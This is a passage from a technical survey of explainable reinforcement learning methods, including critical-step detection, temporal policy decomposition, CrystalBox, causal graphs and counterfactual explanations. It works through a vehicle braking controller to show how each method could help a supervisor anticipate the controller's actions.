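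The controller's plan can also change midway, but a shift in the attribution is poor evidence that it has. When the lorry backs up to the line one second into the stop, the contribution of distance jumps from −0.76 to −1.26. In an undisturbed stop it drifts further, to −1.40, with no change of plan. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, reports on a September 2024 seminar where one group proposed that an agent whose reasons have changed should explain why its explanations differ. The participants left open the question of how to explain changing plans.

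The same report criticises explanations of single actions as too narrow and summaries of whole policies as often too high-level to help. An explanation between the two can cover more time or more states than an explanation of a single action.

### Critical time steps

One way to cover more time is to pick out the moments that decided the result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, did this for complete games. Their method needs only the recorded states, actions and rewards, not the policy network. It fits a model that predicts the final reward $y_i$ of game $i$ from a learned value $F^{(i)}_t$ for each time step:

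$$y_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,F^{(i)}_t + \varepsilon$$

The values come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here captures similarities between time steps and between whole games. The weight $w_t$ gives the importance of step $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

To test fidelity, Guo and colleagues replayed a game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, replaced that run with random actions, and let the policy finish the game. An explanation is good if the run is short and replacing it changes the final reward a great deal. EDGE scored best on the video game Pong and on two contests between simulated robots. The researchers also took the 30 steps most often found critical in 2,000 won games and forced random actions at those steps in new games. In Pong, this cut the win rate by 65 percentage points for EDGE's steps, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by four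 other methods. In the robot contests, EDGE beat the best alternative by only one or two points.

EDGE cannot run alongside a continuing task, because such a task has no final reward for it to predict. Its main version also assigns one weight to each step number, so step 40 has the same weight in every game. That makes sense when games start in similar positions and unfold in similar ways, but a ship's controller runs continuously, so its 40th step does not mark a comparable point in the task.

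A later method, StateMask, scores the current state instead. According to *RICE* (2024), a second network learns when it can replace the policy's action with a random one without changing the final reward. The steps where it cannot are considered important. The trained network needs only the current state, so it could score steps during a run. However, training it requires the controller to take random actions, which in practice calls for a simulator.

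*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with actions that matter only together. It defines the criticality of a moment as the reward lost when $n$ consecutive actions are random, measured over a long but finite stretch of time, so the task does not have to end. Measuring criticality takes many simulated runs, so the method does this beforehand, over 1,000 episodes, and relates the results to a proxy that is quick to compute. During a run, the proxy gives a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the controller can tolerate before the chance of losing more than a set amount of reward reaches 5 per cent.

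The equivalent for the braking rule is the number of steps the vehicle could coast before stopping at the line would require braking at more than 8 m/s². This margin is 20 steps at the start, 10 when the speed has fallen to 4 m/s, and 5 at 2 m/s. It shrinks steadily even though the action stays the same. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in the shooting game Beamrider, where 47 per cent of an agent's losses fell within the smallest 5 per cent of margins. Slightly more than half of the losses came at larger margins, so a large margin does not rule out a loss. A supervisor could use the margin to decide when to pay attention, but it does not explain why the controller acts as it does.

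### Tracing an action back through time

In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) measure how much earlier states and actions affect the current action. They start from a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, estimate those relationships from recorded runs, and chain together one copy of the diagram per time step. To score an earlier value, they shift it by a small amount $\delta$, follow the change through the chain, and divide the resulting change in the current action by $\delta$. They keep random influences as they were in the record, so the altered history differs from the recorded one only because of the shift.

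One of their tests resembles the braking example. A car accelerates as hard as it can, then brakes as hard as it can to stop at an endpoint. The policy uses only the distance remaining, but the causal method also credits the distance travelled, because it determines the distance remaining. Both scores peak at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking, and are zero the rest of the time. The scores locate the decision that shaped the drive, but a supervisor who looked at the display a few seconds later would see a car braking at full force with every input scored at zero.

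Wang and colleagues looked at the importance of earlier steps in the card game blackjack. For the decision at step 4, the player's earlier hands mattered about as much as the latest one, because an extra point in an early hand is still there at the end. Actions mattered less the longer ago they occurred. These scores measure changes in the action-value function, so computing them requires a critic. Scores based on the action alone were zero at most steps, because one extra point rarely changed the choice. They also tested a simulated moon landing. In the results printed in the journal version, *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*, importance peaked three times. The peaks matched free fall, slowing down and touchdown, dividing the landing into stages a person would recognise.

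The method needs completed runs to fit its model. After that, it uses only the past, so it could work during a run, though the published tests all use recorded ones. Two problems would probably grow with the length of the task. Errors in the fitted relationships can accumulate along the chain, and fifty braking decisions make a much longer chain than a hand of blackjack. The model also assumes that the relationships stay constant, which would not hold on a wet road. Because the method uses only the past, it can show how the vehicle came to be braking but not what the braking is for.

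### Phases of a motion

Walking and running repeat, which suggests another unit. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for phases in a trained policy that makes HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move forward. The policy reads 17 inputs and sets six joint torques. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps, grouped similar states together, and chose the number of groups that made the next group most predictable from the current one. The measure of unpredictability was

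$$H_c = -\sum_i p(i)\sum_j p(j\mid i)\,\log p(j\mid i)$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of states in group $i$ and $p(j\mid i)$ is the probability that group $j$ comes next. Ten groups gave the lowest value.

The groups, numbered 0 to 9, correspond to recognisable postures, such as landing on the front leg or leaning back in the air. From nine of them, the most likely next group follows more than 70 per cent of the time. The exception is group 5, from which the runner goes straight back to group 0 about half of the time and otherwise usually goes through an extra landing and jump. Yasui and colleagues then fitted a readable model to each group separately. The body's pitching speed had a notably stronger influence before the extra jump. They argue that an average over the whole run would have diluted this influence, since it is strong only briefly.

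According to the published transition counts, the runner moved to a different group in about 95 per cent of steps, so a typical phase lasts barely longer than one decision. The method therefore improves on single-step explanation mainly by pooling similar moments from many strides rather than by covering a longer stretch of time, and continuity comes from the order of the phases.

The readable models accounted for between 61 and 90 per cent of the variation in the torques, with the worst fit at the impact of the front leg. Yasui and colleagues did all of the analysis after the runs. Assigning a new state to an existing phase should be fast enough to do live. However, the approach depends on repetition, which a single stop at a line lacks, and they leave non-periodic tasks to future work.

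### Explaining a behaviour

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining even though no single action does. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music recommender that answers 10 per cent of all requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but the system recommends the song too often, which an explanation of one recommendation would not show.

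They define a behaviour measure as any function $m(\pi)$ that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, for example, they propose

$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1-\pi(\text{slower}\mid o)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed collection of observations in which another vehicle is close ahead. The measure is the average probability that the policy does not slow down. For a continuous controller, they measure jerkiness as the average squared difference between the actions for consecutive observations. Over the stop in the running example, the braking rule's jerkiness is exactly zero. This one number describes the whole manoeuvre, whereas the attributions changed at every step.

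Measuring a behaviour requires only the policy and a set of observations, not a simulator or reward function. Rachum and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated motorway. They chose six situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later, and tracked the probability of those actions during training. They propose adapting existing methods to explain the resulting number, for instance by using Shapley values to divide $m(\pi)$ among the inputs, but they did not build such a method.

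The main weakness of $m(\pi)$ is that it depends on the choice of observations. Overtaking involves moving left, speeding up and moving back, so a measure of it must combine actions from different moments. If the observations are chosen to suit a policy that pulls out 20 m behind the next car, the measure may give a misleadingly low score to a policy that pulls out at 10 m. With a fixed policy and fixed observations, $m(\pi)$ is also constant. An engineer can compute it before the vehicle sets off, without slowing the control loop, but it does not change with events during the drive. It can therefore explain why the controller tends to brake smoothly, but not why it is braking at a particular moment.

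### Could an expert manage with single steps?

These larger units take extra work, and a critic might reply that experts don't need them. Someone who knows that the vehicle is stopping at a line can watch the explanation change from "mostly speed" to "mostly distance" and recognise an ordinary stop. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) offer the best support for this view in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*. They distinguish reactive explanations, which concern the present moment, from proactive ones, which concern longer-term consequences. People who are told that a car stopped because a pedestrian appeared work out for themselves that it would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Krajna and colleagues conclude that a reactive explanation combined with experience produces a proactive one.

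This seems right for short and familiar manoeuvres. But Krajna and colleagues themselves point to chess and Go, where the use of a move may become clear only much later. The seminar report by Baier and colleagues cites move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which at first looked like a mistake and later proved brilliant. Observers knew the rules and aim of Go, but that was not enough for them to see what the move was for.

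An expert who infers the controller's reason from experience can also get it wrong. A faulty controller might follow the braking rule down to 5 m from the line and then release the brakes. The Shapley calculation at any moment uses only states at the current distance and at the baseline distance of 40 m. Until the vehicle reaches 5 m, every attribution is therefore identical to that of the sound controller, and an expert would read both streams as the same normal stop. When the brakes release, the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s, and the expert has one second to begin emergency braking. Someone who thought to probe the controller's response to a state 4 m from the line would have found the fault while the vehicle was still 20 m away.

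## Explaining an action by predicting what will follow it

A forecast would have exposed the faulty controller that releases the brakes 5 m from the line, without anyone having to guess which state to probe. An explainer with a model of the vehicle starts 20 m from the line at 8 m/s, runs the policy, computes the vehicle's state 0.1 s later, and repeats from that state. In the simulation, the controller releases the brakes after 25 steps, and the vehicle crosses the line 1.25 s later at 4 m/s.

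A model-based explainer answers "why brake?" by reporting what it predicts will follow. If a supervisor asks why the controller brakes instead of coasting, the explainer can forecast the results of both. Its model may describe the environment one step at a time, as here, or predict later outcomes directly. With either kind of model, the answer can include the standstill at the line, which explanations of single actions leave out.

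### Forecasting the stop

At one-second intervals, the braking rule takes the vehicle from 20 m to 12.8, 7.2, 3.2, 0.8 and 0 m from the line. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 90 per cent of the braking the controller commands. A forecast of the stop can either repeat the first action, 1.6 m/s², until the vehicle halts, or rerun the policy every second on the predicted state.

| Time | Sound brakes | Worn brakes, first action replayed | Worn brakes, policy rerun | Command from the rerun policy |
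|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 1.60 m/s² |
| 1 s | 12.8 m | 12.7 m | 12.7 m | 1.69 m/s² |
| 2 s | 7.2 m | 6.9 m | 6.9 m | 1.83 m/s² |
| 3 s | 3.2 m | 2.5 m | 2.7 m | 2.12 m/s² |
| 4 s | 0.8 m | 0.5 m past | 0.3 m | 4.00 m/s² |
| Standstill | at the line | 2.2 m past | 0.03 m past | |

Replaying the first action predicts a stop 2.2 m past the line. The real controller, however, would brake harder after one second, because the vehicle would be closer to the line and moving faster than it would with sound brakes. By deciding ten times a second, the controller would stop the vehicle within a few millimetres of the line. A forecast therefore has to rerun the policy at every step. Replaying the first action would also fail to detect the faulty controller, because that controller's first action is correct.

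Forecasting takes time because the steps have to run in order, each starting from the state before it, whereas an explainer can test a hundred altered inputs at once on suitable hardware. At 67 ms a pass, the speed of the robot network described earlier, fifty steps take 3.4 s, and by then the vehicle is about 2 m from the line. One-second steps need only five passes, or a third of a second, but the forecast would then run the faulty policy at 7.2 m from the line and not again until 3.2 m. It would therefore show the brakes releasing half a second late and the vehicle crossing the line at 3.2 m/s instead of 4 m/s.

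The forecast also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model doesn't account for worn brakes and the explainer replays the first action, the error in distance grows with the square of the time, from 8 cm after one second to 2 m after five. This compounding model error is worse for models learned from data, because each slightly wrong prediction becomes the input for the next one. Rerunning the policy can hide the error. A model that assumes sound brakes correctly predicts a stop at the line, because the real controller compensates for the wear. But it also predicts gentle braking throughout, while the real controller commands more than 2 m/s² over the last two metres.

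### Temporal policy decomposition

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) avoids step-by-step simulation for this reason. It trains a separate prediction for each future time step, so producing an explanation doesn't require running a model of the environment.

The user first chooses an outcome function $o$, which turns each transition into a number between −1 and 1. It could be a reward, or an event that either happens (1) or doesn't (0). The expected future outcome after $h$ steps is

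$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\;\big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\,\big]$$

Here the controller takes action $a$ first, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For an event, $O_h^{\pi}$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$. The explanation is the whole sequence up to a chosen horizon $H$. Adding up the sequence with discounting gives the fixed-horizon value function:

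$$Q_{o,H}^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,O_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Extending the horizon by one step adds one term, which gives a recursion that starts from $Q_{o,0}^{\pi}=0$:

$$Q_{o,h+1}^{\pi}=Q_{o,h}^{\pi}+\gamma^h O_h^{\pi}\qquad\text{so}\qquad O_h^{\pi}=\frac{Q_{o,h+1}^{\pi}-Q_{o,h}^{\pi}}{\gamma^h}$$

An explainer that has the totals for every horizon can recover each step's outcome by subtracting consecutive totals. If the outcome is the distance to the line in metres divided by 20, with one-second steps and $\gamma=1$, the totals for the sound brakes are 1, 1.64, 2.00, 2.16 and 2.20. Multiplying the first total and each later increase by 20 gives the distances, which are 20, 12.8, 7.2, 3.2 and 0.8 m. An ordinary value function would keep only the final total of 2.20, which many other ways of approaching the line would also produce.

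To learn the totals, the explainer goes through recorded transitions. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, with outcome $o$, it draws the next action $a'$ from the policy and adjusts its estimate for each horizon:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow \hat Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,o+\gamma\,\hat Q_{h-1}(s',a')-\hat Q_h(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the current estimate and this step's outcome plus the total for the remaining $h-1$ steps, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Only $a'$ has to come from the policy, not the recorded action $a$, so the explainer can learn what would follow coasting even if the policy would never coast. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values when the explainer stores them in a table, provided that every state-action pair keeps recurring in the data and the learning rate decreases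 at a suitable rate.

They also argue that an explainer could not learn the individual outcomes directly from such mixed data, which seems too strong. The explainer could not learn them by averaging what happened $h$ steps later in the recordings, but $O_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is also the average of $O_{h-1}^{\pi}(s',a')$, so the explainer could update it in the same way as the totals.

For their experiments, Ruggeri and colleagues added fuel and traffic to the Taxi game. Each move uses one unit of fuel and fails one time in ten. They trained a near-optimal policy for 500,000 steps, then trained six explainers for 5 million steps each, one for each event, such as picking up the passenger or running out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecasts put the pick-up at steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they show the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about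 step 18. The two states are almost the same, but the forecasts show that the policy's threshold for refuelling lies between them.

In another state, the policy moves the taxi south instead of east. The forecast for south shows an early pick-up and drop-off, but also a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If the taxi moved east, it would refuel first. South still has the higher expected return over 30 steps. A supervisor who considers that risk too high could object before the fuel runs out.

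Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event, for actions that the policy chose, and reached 0.78 for other actions. The predictions are accurate on average, as the researchers conclude, but answering "why not east?" requires predictions for an action the policy did not choose, where a single answer can be badly wrong. The sequences also give each step's probabilities separately, so they cannot show whether the futures in which the taxi refuels are the same ones in which it delivers the passenger late.

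### Splitting the return by reward component

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, divide the future by what the reward measures. Many rewards are sums of components. For a controller that picks the quality of a video stream, the components are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. CrystalBox predicts a separate return for each component $c$, and these add up to the ordinary action value:

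$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The braking rule shows how this differs from a decomposition by time. One aim that leads to the rule is to keep down the squared deceleration, summed over the metres travelled. Suppose that this is one component of the reward, counted as a cost without discounting, and compare braking now with coasting for one second first:

| | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
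|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 18.4 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 51.2 |
| Coast, then brake | 0 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 0 | 85.3 |

CrystalBox would report the totals alongside totals for other components, such as stopping at the line. Temporal policy decomposition would report the rows, which show that coasting looks better for one second and much worse afterwards. An explainer can break down its predictions by both component and time, since the outcome function can be a single reward component.

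Patel and colleagues wanted to explain controllers whose results depend on conditions nobody can model well, such as the future capacity of an internet connection. They replay recorded network conditions in a simulator, let the trained policy run, and add up the discounted rewards for each component. A neural network then learns to predict these sums from the state and the action. Some runs start with an exploratory action, so that the predictor also covers actions the policy would avoid.

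The motivating example for CrystalBox compares two moments in a video stream with similar histories. The controller chose medium quality at the first moment and high quality at the second, and LIME listed much the same inputs as important for both choices. CrystalBox predicted that choosing high quality would lead to stalling at the first moment but not at the second.

CrystalBox was tested on a deployed video controller with discrete actions and on a controller with continuous actions that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The tests measured fidelity by comparing the predicted returns with the returns that followed under recorded conditions kept out of training. CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods that simulate futures from sampled recordings, for all three components of the return in both controllers, and for alternative actions as well as chosen ones. It produced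 explanations in less than 10 ms, while the sampling methods took 50 to 250 ms. When used to raise alarms for the video controller, it caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods missed all the long stalls. The sampling methods detected large drops in quality more often, but with more false alarms.

These are the most encouraging results in this family of methods for near-real-time use, and they include continuous control. CrystalBox forecasts performance well compared with sampling, although Patel and colleagues did not compare it with other learned predictors of returns. The sending-rate controller was easier to explain once its policy was finished. When they trained it together with the predictor, giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictor, probably because the returns kept changing as the policy changed.

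### Graphs and causal models

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes an early method for predicting what a policy will do. Its abstracted policy graph has a node for each group of states that the policy treats alike, and arrows with the probabilities of moving between groups. To build the graph, the algorithm sorts recorded transitions by action, then repeatedly splits the groups on the yes-or-no feature that makes the most difference to the value function. A supervisor can follow the arrows from the current node to see what the controller will probably do next.

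In tests on a made-up manufacturing task, where some items require others, the graphs stayed small even with about a billion states. Predictions several steps ahead were consistently correct when the results of actions were certain. When the results were uncertain, predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they were. The arrows show averages over all the states in a group, and the states that the controller reaches may differ from those averages. The method also needs discrete actions. A controller with real-valued actions rarely repeats one exactly, so grouping states by action could leave almost every state in its own group.

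Causal models are used to identify which facts about the world produce an action or an outcome. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build them for planners, programs that compute a policy from explicit rewards and transition probabilities. They write that computation as a set of equations and look for variables whose values cause the action. A variable counts as a cause if changing it would change the action, possibly after $k$ other variables have changed. Its responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, so a variable that can change the action alone scores 1. Their algorithm, Mean RESP, averages these scores over many combinations of changes. The exact version becomes impractical as variables are added, but a sampling version stays fast. Nashed and colleagues prove that the sampling version never reports a false cause, although it can miss a real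 one.

An explainer that reports only the most probable future can make a reasonable action look like a mistake. In one example, a robot moves left although the likelier result, with a probability of 0.6, leads to a goal worth −50. The less likely result leads to a goal worth +80, and Mean RESP finds that this goal contributes most to the value of moving left.

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with about 200 people each, using clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In the first, participants ranked seven explanations of the same manoeuvre. They preferred causal explanations to earlier heuristic ones of the same type, and explanations based on the current traffic to those based on rewards or transition probabilities. In the second, some participants imagined being passengers and others imagined being drivers who could take over. The two groups rated explanations about future states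 differently, so a forecast that suits a passenger may not suit someone supervising the car. Both studies measured participants' opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them predict what the car would do.

Most of this framework cannot be applied to a neural network. The network contains no readable table of rewards or transition probabilities to change, as Nashed and colleagues point out, so only its inputs can be changed. Mean RESP then becomes another way of probing the policy.

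*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates causal relationships from recordings of a trained agent and shows them as a graph. Experts first choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For every pair of variables, a statistical model predicts the change in one from the other, adjusting for the rest. If the estimated effect is clearly above or below zero, the graph gets an arrow between the two. A local version repeats the estimate for the current state and gives each arrow a strength.

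Zhang and colleagues used the local graphs to predict agents' actions in four games, and between 86 and 91 per cent of the predictions were correct. The graphs were more accurate than a decision tree by about 6 percentage points in the strategy game MicroRTS and by smaller margins in two other games, but less accurate in the simplest. Building a graph took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for older methods of causal discovery. Eight experienced players of strategy games also answered questions about what would happen next. They got all eight answers right with the local graphs and four of eight with SHAP values and a view of earlier states. With only eight answers per condition, this study with players is exploratory, as Zhang and colleagues say.

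Recordings may also not reveal which inputs a controller responds to. During the stop in the running example, the squared speed is always 3.2 times the distance. From a log that contains only such stops, an engineer cannot tell whether the controller responds to speed, to distance or to both, whatever statistical model they fit. They can tell from a single probe at 20 m and 2 m/s, because it breaks that fixed ratio.

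### Influence predictors trained with the policy

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a trained policy keeps no record of which rewards shaped it. They preserve some of that information by training extra models, called influence predictors, alongside the policy. Each predictor learns from a single source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object:

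$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The absolute value makes a penalty count as strongly as a reward of the same size. When a user asks why the agent didn't go down, a simulator produces the agent's path and the user's alternative. The explainer compares the average influences along the two paths and fills in a sentence with the result. It might say that the lower path passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

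In the main study, 81 people watched an agent cross a small grid and predicted its route, without knowing at first which objects were dangerous. Of those given these explanations, 86 per cent got both scored predictions right, compared with 55 per cent of those given none. The figure was 67 per cent for people shown the average action values of the two paths and 63 per cent for people shown a heat map of values. Only the difference between these explanations and no explanation was statistically significant, so simply showing people the value function did not clearly help. Still, the study tested the ability to predict the controller, which a supervisor needs.

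Combined, the influence predictors picked the agent's own action only 72 per cent of the time, rising to 83 per cent in states with a strong influence. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the formula takes the maximum over the next actions. The predictor for a hazard therefore estimates how quickly an agent could reach the hazard if it tried, whereas CrystalBox estimates what the policy will actually incur. For the braking rule, the influence of a penalty for crossing the line would grow as the vehicle approached the line, even though the rule always stops the vehicle in time.

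### What a finished controller allows

An operator who bought only a trained policy cannot add influence predictors, because these predictors learn during the policy's training. CrystalBox works on a finished policy but needs the policy's reward components and a simulator with recorded conditions. It also predicts better when it reads the policy network's internal representation of the state, which a supplier may withhold. If the reward components are missing, an operator could replace them with their own measures, such as braking effort or distance past the line. The predictor would then forecast what the operator cares about, which may differ from what the designers rewarded.

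Temporal policy decomposition needs only the policy and enough recorded transitions, without the reward function or a simulator. A log from normal operation could supply transitions for the actions the controller takes, but it would contain few examples of coasting where the controller brakes, so forecasts for the alternatives would be based on little data. Ruggeri and colleagues have tested the method only with discrete states and actions, and leave continuous problems such as radio networks to future work. With real-valued inputs, a neural network would have to replace the table, and the convergence proof would no longer apply.

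A continuing task also needs a cutoff. Beyond a horizon of $H$ steps, the part of the value that the explanation leaves out can be as large as

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and the 30 steps used for the taxi, the omitted part can be as large as 74 out of a possible 100. Little of interest happens later in the taxi task because the trips end, but a ship's controller has no such end. A forecast would need 459 steps to guarantee that the omitted part is below 1, or 46 s in a loop that runs ten times a second. This is a worst case, and most of those steps may be uneventful, but a 30-step forecast cannot show whether they are.

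Even a perfect forecast does not show how the network arrived at the action. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs describe an agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning, which is also true of every forecast described here. Starting from 20 m away at 8 m/s, a controller that ignored distance and braked at 1.6 m/s² for five seconds would have the same second-by-second forecast as the braking rule. But if a lorry backed up to the line one second into the stop, as in the earlier example, the braking rule would brake harder, while the other controller would hit the lorry.

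## Finding counterfactual explanations by optimisation

A supervisor who sees the vehicle brake at 1.6 m/s² may ask why it does not brake more gently, at 1.0 m/s². A forecast shows that if the vehicle braked at 1.0 m/s² from 20 m, it would cross the line at 4.9 m/s. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to differ for the controller to choose 1.0 m/s². STACHE's exhaustive search for such conditions does not work with real-valued speeds and distances, so explainers for continuous control use optimisation instead.

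### Changing the input or changing the past

One form of the problem looks for a different input:

$$\min_{s'}\; D(s,s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s')\in B,\quad s'\in\mathcal{F}$$

Here $D$ measures the change from the current state $s$ to the alternative $s'$, $B$ contains the actions that would answer the question, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the physically possible states. $B$ is usually a range because a search almost never hits an exact real number, as Remman and Lekkas point out in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025).

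The other form keeps the starting state and looks for different actions:

$$\min_{a'_0,\dots,a'_n}\; D\big((a_0,\dots,a_n),(a'_0,\dots,a'_n)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\tau')>G(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded run, $\tau'$ is the run that the alternative actions would have produced, and $G$ is the total reward. Changing the input requires only the policy and some knowledge of which states are possible. Changing the actions also requires a measure of the outcome, and a simulator or model to work out where the other actions would have led. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's run with a counterfactual one.

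Most methods for changing the input come from research on classifiers. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the definition of a counterfactual explanation used for classifiers does not carry over to an agent that makes decisions in sequence. A rejected loan applicant who learns that higher savings would have changed the decision can start saving, but a vehicle can change its distance to the line only by driving.

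### Why not brake at 1.0?

The braking rule outputs 1.0 m/s² whenever $v^2=2d$. At 8 m/s the distance would have to be 32 m, and at 20 m the speed would have to be 6.32 m/s. Every other point on that curve is also a correct answer, such as 24.5 m at 7 m/s. To choose the nearest point, someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second. With $D$ as the straight-line distance, the answers differ widely:

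| Change in distance that counts as much as 1 m/s | Nearest state with braking of 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 20.3 m, 6.37 m/s |
| 10 m | 27.6 m, 7.43 m/s |
| 1 km | 32.0 m, 8.00 m/s |

An engineer who stored distances in kilometres and forgot to rescale them would get the result in the last row, and a supervisor would conclude that only distance matters.

The vehicle cannot jump to any of these states, because it cannot move back 12 m or lose 1.68 m/s in an instant. However, if it had braked at 1.0 m/s² from 32 m, it would have reached 20 m at 6.32 m/s. The two answers that change a single input therefore describe two moments of the same gentler stop. A more useful answer is that braking should have started 12 m earlier, or 1.5 s earlier if the vehicle approached at a steady 8 m/s. The rule would have braked then if its inputs had included the stop. A traffic light may still have been green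 at that point, but an optimiser that changes only the current distance and speed cannot show this.

The same problem can make an answer useless. Gajcin and Dusparic's *ACTER* (2024) opens with an example in which a car crashes into another on a motorway. The car would have avoided the crash in the lane to its left or right, and both alternatives change the state equally little. But another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so the car could have reached only the right lane.

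One remedy is to measure distance in actions. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches forward from the current state for a short sequence of actions leading to a state where the policy makes the requested choice. From 20 m at 8 m/s, braking at 3.2 m/s² for 0.8 s would bring the vehicle to 14.5 m at 5.4 m/s, where the rule brakes at 1.0 m/s². RACCER also favours sequences that the policy would be likely to follow. The rule would never follow this sequence, because the rule brakes at 1.6 m/s² all the way to the line. In two grid games, RACCER found an answer for 75 and 81 per cent of requests, and most failures were requests for actions that the trained agent would never take in the situation.

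### A learned policy for alternative actions

ACTER searches the past. Given a crash, it looks for a similar sequence of earlier actions that would have avoided it. In a motorway simulator, it found at least one for 89 per cent of 247 crashes, looking back five decisions each time. The controller had five discrete actions. For real-valued actions, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the change as

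$$D=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the original action makes the change relative, which suits insulin doses better than it suits brakes. Suppose the vehicle coasted until it was 20 m from the line, and $\delta=0.01$. Changing one coasting step to braking at 1.0 m/s² adds 100 to $D$, while doubling the braking in a later step from 1.6 to 3.2 adds about 1. This measure would steer the search away from "brake earlier".

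Dong, Zhang and Feng do not search separately for each recorded run. They train a second policy $\mu$, the counterfactual policy, to generate alternatives for a whole set of runs. They first replace the requirement of a better outcome with a trade-off:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau'(\mu))-\lambda D\,\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward each unit of change must add. This makes finding the explanation an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they solve with TD3, a standard algorithm for training deterministic policies with continuous actions. The algorithm runs $\mu$ in the simulator from the first state of a recorded run and subtracts $\lambda D$ from the reward at the last step. Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), describes giving this signal only at the last step as a limitation, especially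 for long or finely controlled tasks.

Optimising the trade-off can rule out an answer that satisfies the original problem. In the paper's illustration, an hour of insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7. With $\lambda=1$, the value in the diabetes experiments, the alternative scores 12.57, below the 12.8 for changing nothing. The counterfactual policy also takes only the state as input, not the recorded actions. Two runs that start in the same state therefore get the same alternative, even if the original controller acted quite differently in them.

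Some decisions may not be open to change. A doctor might prescribe 0.03 units of insulin per step whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. To respect such rules, Dong, Zhang and Feng build an augmented decision process that leaves out the restricted states. When the patient enters one, the fixed rule sets the doses until the patient leaves it, and this whole period becomes a single transition in the augmented process, so the same algorithm works unchanged.

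The method was tested on a simulator of type 1 diabetes and on Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. Each recorded run lasted 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of test runs for which at least one of several attempts earned more reward than the recorded run.

| | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, several patients | Lander, one gravity | Lander, several gravities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
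| Original controller, run again | 44 | 39 | 61 | 50 |
| Counterfactual policy | 53 | 44 | 81 | 82 |
| Same, original controller acts in restricted states | 47 | 40 | 65 | 54 |
| Same, fixed rule acts in restricted states | 53 | 48 | 31 | 42 |

The top row shows that rerunning the original controller beat the recorded run in 39 to 61 per cent of cases, so a higher reward alone is weak evidence that the changed actions caused it. The test sets were also small, with 18 runs for diabetes and 12 for the lander. For the single patient, the counterfactual policy improved on the rerun controller by fewer than two runs out of 18. The lander results are stronger. The fixed rule did badly there, probably because it set both engine commands to zero whenever the lander was hardly moving sideways.

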